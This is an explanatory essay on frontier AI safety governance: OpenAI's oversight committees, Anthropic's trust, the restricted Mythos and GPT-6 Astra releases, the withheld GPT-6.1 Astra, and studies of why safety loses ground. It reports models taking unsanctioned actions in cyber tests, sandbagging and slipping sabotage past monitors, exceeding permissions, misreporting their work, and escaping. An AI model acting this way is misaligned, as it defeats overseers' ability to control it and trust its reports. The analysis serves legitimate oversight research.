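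The advisory group is weak by design. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair and may decide without it, since the group has no power to "filibuster". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that the framework did not name the members either. The committee has to provide the independent check because the chief executive is also responsible for revenue, though there is a case for giving the final decision to one person, who can act quickly and take responsibility.

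OpenAI formed that committee in May 2024, the month it broke up the Superalignment team, as Carrier Management (2024) reported. Altman was a member until September, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, though at that stage this was only a promise by the company.

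The promise became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Delaware's attorney general did not object, and California's agreed not to oppose the plan in court after securing concessions, according to Fortune (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the state's terms.

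Several of the conditions affect releases:

- The committee can stop the release of a new product, according to Delaware's attorney general, whose statement The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
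- The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its powers over the company.
- When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The campaign group Not for Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of the 20 concessions.

The last condition comes close to strict priority, because directors may not weigh a danger to the public against lost sales. But the mission is to benefit humanity, so they can still weigh the danger against the good a model might do. They could also argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to pursue its mission, which would let them consider lost sales after all. The condition applies to directors, but the framework lets the chief executive delegate a release decision to someone who may not be a director.

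Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in the Inquirer's report, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to LAist. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has since joined the committee and the foundation's board, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

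The committee's power is more useful than the board's was in 2023, because the committee can stop a model's release without removing Altman. But it depends on part-time directors getting the right information in time. The company's staff run the tests and write the reports, and much of Toner's worry in 2023 was about the quality of the information the board had received.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

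Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

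The condition about overall risk limits OpenAI the most. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers each ask both models for help once. The rival's model refuses half of them and OpenAI's refuses 99%, independently of each other. An attacker fails only if both refuse, so about 505 get help. If OpenAI lowers its model's refusal rate to 60%, the model is still safer than the rival's, but about 700 attackers now get help, so OpenAI could not honestly say that the overall risk had stayed the same.

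The exception makes more sense if attackers can keep asking. If the rival's model eventually helps all 1,000, OpenAI's refusals protect nobody from these attackers, and they may also block legitimate research. But OpenAI's leaders would make this estimate while losing customers to the rival, so the public announcement is an important safeguard that would let outsiders challenge the estimate.

### Anthropic's trust after the stock-market listing

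Anthropic's closest equivalent to the OpenAI Foundation is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trust has no general power to halt a release. To stop one, it would have to persuade the directors it chose, or replace them, and the directors would have to overrule the chief executive. That is slower than an order from OpenAI's committee, and if the chief executive resisted, it could end in the kind of dismissal that failed at OpenAI.

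The 2023 design also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule survived Anthropic's listing in November 2026, it is probably harder to use now that the shares are spread among many more investors. But with the company listed, a dispute would also affect the share price within minutes. Anthropic is worth about $1.3 trillion, so a 10% fall would cost shareholders, including employees, $130 billion, which is more than all of OpenAI was worth when its staff revolted.

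### Restricted releases: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A company can restrict who gets access to a model instead of withholding it entirely. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave access to a limited group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

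The value of such a head start depends on how fast the defenders work. If a model finds 1,000 serious flaws and defenders can fix ten a day, they need 100 days. If a comparable model becomes public after 60 days, 400 flaws are still open. Anthropic chose which organisations to trust with early access and gave up sales to everyone else during the head start. Organisations outside the group, such as small hospitals, had to rely on others to fix the software they used.

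Restricting access does little to stop a model from misbehaving by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute is about as trustworthy a user as a company could choose, but it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Most were by Mythos 5, a later model in the same line. The actions included attempts to create false online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

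OpenAI faced both dangers with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

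The standard version refuses advanced security work, such as writing code to prove that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders later. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so it was willing to annoy some customers for the sake of protection.

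OpenAI's evidence that the restrictions were sufficient is encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. Separate filters should catch many of these, so that chance is not the risk in normal use, but it shows how much OpenAI's safeguards depend on the filters.

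OpenAI also planted tempting targets in some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Even 300 runs without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%, by the same calculation used for deaths per mile in driverless cars.

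Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that, when testers told Astra to evade oversight, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's monitors. One of OpenAI's main protections against misbehaviour is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, so this finding weakens the case for release. OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. That is reasonable if the alignment tests are reliable, but a deceptive model would try to pass them.

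### Did the chain of decision work for Astra?

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. That version did not include such a standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped short of a complete halt on Astra, pausing work that did not meet its new controls and allowing other work to continue. Axios wrote that the slowdown might be the first that a frontier developer had publicly attributed to cyber risk.

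Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether it had defined the Critical standard before continuing the work. In its September announcement, OpenAI describes the safeguards it added and concludes that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it does not set a general standard that the next Critical model would also have to meet. As the Michael Dukakis Institute points out, OpenAI both defined the Critical level and assessed Astra against it. The institute credits the company with disclosing an unusual amount, including facts against its own interest.

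OpenAI's announcement and safety overview do not state who approved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, what the advisory group recommended or whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the decision. For deployment decisions, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the 2025 arrangements, under which Altman or his delegate would have made the decision. The committee could have intervened, but the public can't tell whether it examined the evidence and agreed or left the matter to the company.

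Two other facts make that silence more important. In August, while OpenAI was assessing Astra, it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The committee's chair, Kolter, also co-founded Gray Swan, which helped test Astra's resistance to attack. Neither fact shows that anyone misjudged the model, but both are good reasons to publish who reviewed the evidence and how the committee handled Kolter's connection to Gray Swan.

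Other developers share this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers generally keep discretion at the main decision points and that most have no independent oversight of their safety decisions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: what failed, and what refusal cost

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas.

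1. **Honesty about its work.** The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done.
2. **Staying within its permissions.** It went ahead without asking the user, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being "lazy" when it meets an obstacle. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer database, but the agent lacks the password. A lazy agent gives up at once, while a persistent one may look for another way in, which becomes more likely the more that training rewards finishing the job. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, so OpenAI was refusing to sell a model that was in some respects more useful.

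The Preparedness Framework does not track either failure as a dangerous capability, but both matter under it because a model with strong cyber abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and reliably following instructions can be one such safeguard. OpenAI had also promised in May 2025, after GPT-4o flattered users, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. It kept that promise with its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, whether or not the promise was the reason for the decision.

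Almost everything known about these tests comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) and other news reports rely on statements by Jain, who gave no failure rates and did not name the person who made the decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model failed badly or narrowly, or whether the advisory group recommended against releasing it. There is little reason to doubt that the model failed, since a company gains nothing obvious by inventing deceptive behaviour in its own product. But OpenAI could have had additional reasons for cancelling the launch.

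The refusal also cost OpenAI less than it first appears, because the company was already selling close substitutes. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. A spokesperson said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Suppose the new model would have earned $100 million a month, but customers who can't have it spend $90 million of that on the existing models instead. Withholding it then costs OpenAI $10 million a month, compared with $100 million if it had nothing else to sell.

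Releasing the model had also become riskier. OpenAI had just paused training on its most capable models after another escape, and was still disclosing earlier incidents. A new agent that exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions could have caused the next incident, in a customer's systems. Even a company that weighed safety against revenue, rather than putting safety first, might well have refused to release it too.

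The decision still had real disadvantages for OpenAI. The company made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it usually presents new products, and it competes with Anthropic for the programmers who attend. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, which they failed to do with GPT-4o in April 2025, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if its only competitive new model failed those tests.

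OpenAI said it would focus on making future, more capable models safer. It did not announce that it had deleted GPT-6.1 Astra or stopped its own staff from using it, and Jain said the company's "extremely high bar" applied when it shipped models to users. A model can still harm outsiders even if it is never released, as in the Hugging Face breach.

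## Evidence from many companies, and explanations of why safety loses ground

The nine cases involve a few well-known companies, mostly while reporters, courts or regulators were watching them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of workplaces. It reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI work", the industry's term for companies' internal work on fairness, safety, privacy and transparency.

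The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed papers with evidence gathered from people working in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, but only two included controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of how staff describe their work, but much weaker evidence of which practices prevent harm.

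### More roles and rules, but little more time

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who did not think fairness had anything to do with their work. Testing for bias depended on volunteers, and some companies told staff to deal with public scandals instead of looking for harmful bias.

Studies from 2023 onwards describe more organised work. Companies had created jobs such as AI ethics specialist, written internal policies, set up review boards and adopted free software for measuring bias. Sampling may explain part of the change, since researchers can easily find a specialist once the job exists. But in a study that Deng and colleagues include, Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they also thought ethics had become more important.

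More than 120 of the 161 papers, about three quarters, report that companies give safety work a lower priority than building and launching AI. This figure doesn't measure how many companies neglect safety work. The interview studies had only 27 participants on average, and frustrated people may be more willing to talk. Still, the complaint appears from the earliest papers to the latest, so a few unhappy workplaces probably can't account for it.

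Staff say their teams are badly short of people, especially designers and policy experts, because managers assign engineers to the main product first. They also have to fit their tests into the product team's schedule, so they check for bias only superficially. Managers often resist work that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find all this harder than large companies do, because they are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated team.

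More than 120 papers also report a lack of knowledge or training, even among people whose job is responsible AI. For example, Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many participants ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. If a biased model has a 10% chance of passing each of 20 independent measures, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of passing at least one.

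Staff who lack enough time or knowledge may fill in documents only because a rule requires it, and some worry that their fairness tests are just for show. A company can therefore have many more roles, policies and tools than it had in 2019 and still protect people hardly any better.

The evidence is less informative about frontier developers. Deng and colleagues stopped collecting papers in August 2025, most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants were mostly Western. The review reports that about 80% of papers had American participants in one passage and 38% in another, but only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Their findings are unflattering to large technology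 companies, so there is no obvious sign that Microsoft influenced them.

### The arguments that persuade managers

Across these studies, staff described four arguments that could win more support from their managers:

1. The work need not take much effort if the tools fit the way teams already build products.
2. It pays in the long run, through trust, reputation and fewer legal problems.
3. Customers are asking for it now.
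4. The law requires it, or soon will.

Staff often use the second argument, but researchers disagree about it. Deng and colleagues cite Zimmer and colleagues, who wanted companies to make the long-term financial value of responsible AI central to their strategy. Other researchers found that companies adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity, or followed ethical practices only when doing so suited the business.

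Both sides have a point, because arguing for safety on grounds of profit works only when safety is profitable. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year. If it prevents $3 million in lost sales and lawsuits, a manager who cares only about profit will pay for it. If it prevents $1 million of such losses and $10 million of harm to strangers, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered, the same manager will refuse, and a colleague who has always used that argument will have no good reply.

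The legal argument can work in both situations, since a large enough fine makes harming strangers expensive for the company. It can work even before regulation is in place. Many of the papers report that companies wrote policies and hired staff because they expected regulation.

### Rating the frontier developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, is the nearest thing to a survey of frontier developers. It scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks as they stood in 2025, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company scored less for writing that it "may" do something than for promising to do it. Two researchers drafted the scores and two others checked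 them.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

The scores are low partly because SaferAI looked for practices that older industries have had decades to develop. But a company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%. That weakens the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, although no company has yet tried to keep all of those commitments at once.

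SaferAI also scored "risk culture", meaning how leaders and staff treat danger in their daily work.

| Part of risk culture | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' stated commitment to managing risk | Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI, 50% | Google DeepMind and Meta, 10% |
| Attention to risk in daily work | NVIDIA, 75% | Anthropic and xAI, 50%; eight companies, 10% or less |
| Freedom to raise concerns | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Scores varied widely |

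xAI did fairly well on the first two, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Yet Grok was making millions of sexualised pictures around New Year 2026. SaferAI acknowledges that it takes promises at face value, so it may overrate a company that breaks them and underrate one that does good work without describing it.

A rating like this also can't show whether a company has set a threshold low enough to catch a danger in time. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

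A rating also can't show whether a good arrangement works when it matters. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but in June 2026 on-call staff advised that the test behind the Hugging Face breach did not have to stop, and the group can't correct decisions it doesn't see. All 12 companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, which makes Anthropic's heavy redactions of METR's study less surprising.

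The AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers more of what companies do than SaferAI's rating does. SaferAI says the index has 33 indicators in six areas, and that broader ratings like it take account of safety research and model cards. The index puts Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, 21% to 20%. SaferAI attributes this to Meta's more detailed description of threats and Google DeepMind's frequent use of words like "may". The one-point gap is too small to mean much, but the two results show how much a ranking depends on what the raters count. SaferAI's rating doesn't count Meta's rules on romantic chats with children, because it assesses safety frameworks, which deal only with catastrophic risks.

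### How people get used to danger

Well-meaning people can come to take more risk for reasons that weak promises don't explain. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to breaking a safety norm. The paper contrasts these people with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows the danger, weighs it against the profit and goes ahead. Normalisation can happen without such a manager, because competent people can sincerely believe they are being safe.

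The process has four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, "structural secrecy" (the way an organisation's divisions keep information from reaching decision-makers), and weakening independent oversight. Two disasters show how these work.

In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather because the seals in its booster rockets might fail. NASA launched it anyway, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had found eroded seals after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The launch had already been delayed several times, and under that pressure engineers had to show that launching was dangerous, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Kroll and colleagues point out that knowledge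 of the hazard was also scattered among teams at NASA and its contractors.

Past success is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the calculation used for driverless cars, 24 flights without a disaster are consistent with a 12% chance of disaster on each flight. If those flights took place in warmer weather, they are even weaker evidence about the risk on a freezing morning. AI developers have a similar problem because a new model may be able to do things that its harmless predecessors could not.

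Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had adapted an old design to compete with a new Airbus, partly to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It gave MCAS more power over time and judged each change acceptable. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence, although the two versions differed in important ways. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who objected.

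Parts of the AI cases fit this explanation well. OpenAI's testers had to justify their unease about GPT-4o, while the company treated users' clicks as enough evidence to launch. Before the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages, but the leaders who restarted the tests did not know about it. The fourth mechanism fits less well, because frontier AI has never had strong independent oversight that could weaken. Barkett and colleagues say it is perhaps the most advanced of the mechanisms in AI, but most of their evidence is that companies write and enforce their own rules.

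Other conduct looks more calculated. Cruise admitted filing a false report about a pedestrian its car had dragged, and X's first response to the outcry over Grok was to sell access to subscribers. The difference matters for the remedy, because a large fine may deter a manager who is weighing profit against harm but has less effect on people who sincerely believe nothing is wrong.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in all five industries it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. Researchers who look for normalisation are likely to find it, though. Barkett and colleagues admit that resignations and rewritten safety policies would look the same at a company that was learning from experience. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether policy changes follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which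 would suggest drift.

By that test, OpenAI was learning when it required monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause looks more like drift, since the company gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. But Anthropic announced and defended the change, whereas people who normalise a danger usually don't notice. Outsiders also often lack the evidence to apply the test. SaferAI, for example, found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

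### Oversight without influence

Safety staff can also lose ground even when nobody has grown used to the danger. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a company with an ethics committee may behave as if it had none. One is "ethics washing", where the company sets up the committee mainly to look responsible. The other is "ethics suppression", where the company may be sincere, but the committee loses influence because it can only advise, has too little time, or shares responsibility with too many other departments.

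Suppose two committees each review 20 launches a year, and neither delays any of them. The first has never had the power to delay a launch. The second used to delay four a year, but managers now send it the evidence only two days before each launch. The first is ethics washing if the company set it up for show, and the second is suppression. A third committee might delay nothing because teams fix their problems before the review. An outsider can't tell these cases apart by counting delays, and would need to know what each committee asked for and whether it got it.

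OpenAI's Superalignment team resembles the second committee, because the company gave it a prominent role but, according to people familiar with its work, routinely refused its requests for computing power. Neither idea explains Meta's chatbot rules, which were bad for children. Legal, policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist all reviewed and approved the rules, and there is no sign that managers ignored their advice.

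Frimpong's evidence is fairly thin. It comes from one researcher's reading of public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, without interviews. Frimpong also chose the companies partly for their past disputes over ethics or governance. At Google, for example, the dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led to a public argument about whether the company tolerated dissent. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, but still saw the company as a sign that mature oversight can weaken under pressure. If both conflict and its absence count as support, it is hard to see what would count against the idea.

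### Do the explanations fit the models that companies held back?

An explanation built only from failures can mislead even if every detail is right. Suppose companies launch 90 products under production pressure and 10 without it, and that 9 of the 90 and 1 of the 10 cause serious harm. Anyone who studies only the ten failures will find that nine happened under pressure. But the failure rate is 10% in both groups, so pressure made no difference. Studying decisions to hold back a release or a training run helps correct this bias, because companies faced pressure in those cases too.

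Some of these decisions fit the explanations. OpenAI's broad pause in September 2026 came after another of its models had escaped. If people accept a danger because nothing has gone wrong, a visible accident should make them stop accepting it, at least for a while. OpenAI was also under less pressure than usual to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was already selling close substitutes.

Anthropic's decisions are harder to explain. In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face breach, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws, and it lost sales as a result. Information about the danger evidently reached people with the authority to act, and they acted on it, which is the opposite of what one would expect from structural secrecy or ethics suppression. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model. Its chief executive said that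 no incident had prompted the delay, but OpenAI's breach had alarmed him and may have influenced him.

It is therefore better to think of the four mechanisms as making failure more likely, not inevitable. Frimpong accepts this, and expects ethics staff to have more or less influence depending on public scrutiny, regulation and competition. But an account that fits both a launch and a delay is of limited use until somebody says in advance which one to expect. Barkett and colleagues make such a prediction about changes in policy, but not about individual releases.

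### Remedies from other industries

Barkett and colleagues base their remedies on what was missing before past disasters, and have not tested them at an AI company. One remedy is to require fresh evidence of safety before each stage of a release, which puts the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed. This is close to giving safety strict priority. Another is a "pre-mortem", in which a team works out before launch how its decisions could lead to a disaster.

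Their main structural proposal is to have safety staff report to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for the launch date, and to let them stop a launch without those managers' consent. NASA's safety engineers, by contrast, reported to managers who were under pressure to launch. Few frontier developers describe an independent reporting line for safety staff. SaferAI found that only Anthropic's framework described a senior risk officer in any detail, and that seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audit.

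But formal independence is not enough. The FAA was separate from Boeing but relied on Boeing's employees. In 2023, OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the staff accept his dismissal. Deng and colleagues report that boards set up to review algorithms are rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority or resources.

Another proposal is to require a written answer to every safety objection. An employee would record the concern, the manager who wanted to proceed would reply, and someone outside that chain of command would review both. Barkett and colleagues argue for this because, before the Challenger disaster, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, people raised concerns through the proper channels and others overruled them through proper procedures. In the GPT-4o case, a duty to reply might have led someone to ask the testers what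 felt off. But the written answers could become a formality, like much of the documentation in Deng and colleagues' review. A company could guard against this by checking a sample of old answers against what happened later.

No-fault reporting lets staff report mistakes and near misses without fear of punishment. American aviation has an anonymous scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is meant to find weaknesses in the system rather than assign blame. Barkett and colleagues recommend a version for AI but don't estimate how many accidents the aviation scheme has prevented. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI. Many airlines fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies can run a thousand agents at once, so a detailed report would often identify the company it came from. The protection should cover only the employee who makes the report, and the company should still have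 to tell its victims.

Insurance would change what danger costs a company. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm but could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cares only about money won't buy it. If the law required insurance for the full $100 billion, the safeguard would lower a fair premium from $1 billion to $500 million a year, and the developer would save money by buying it.

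Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that evidence from other industries is mixed. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, audited customers and paid for safety research, while others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

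Trout expects insurance to do the most to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because the market does little to prevent them. But Trout thinks governments would have to require insurance. In Trout's view, the best insurer would be a specialist, ideally owned jointly by the AI developers it covers so that each has a reason to watch the others. The law would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. The company did not fund the article but could benefit from such a law.

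Setting the premium would be the hardest part, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base it on. If the insurer in the example wrongly put the chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, the safeguard would cut the premium by only $50 million, and the developer would again have no financial reason to buy the safeguard.
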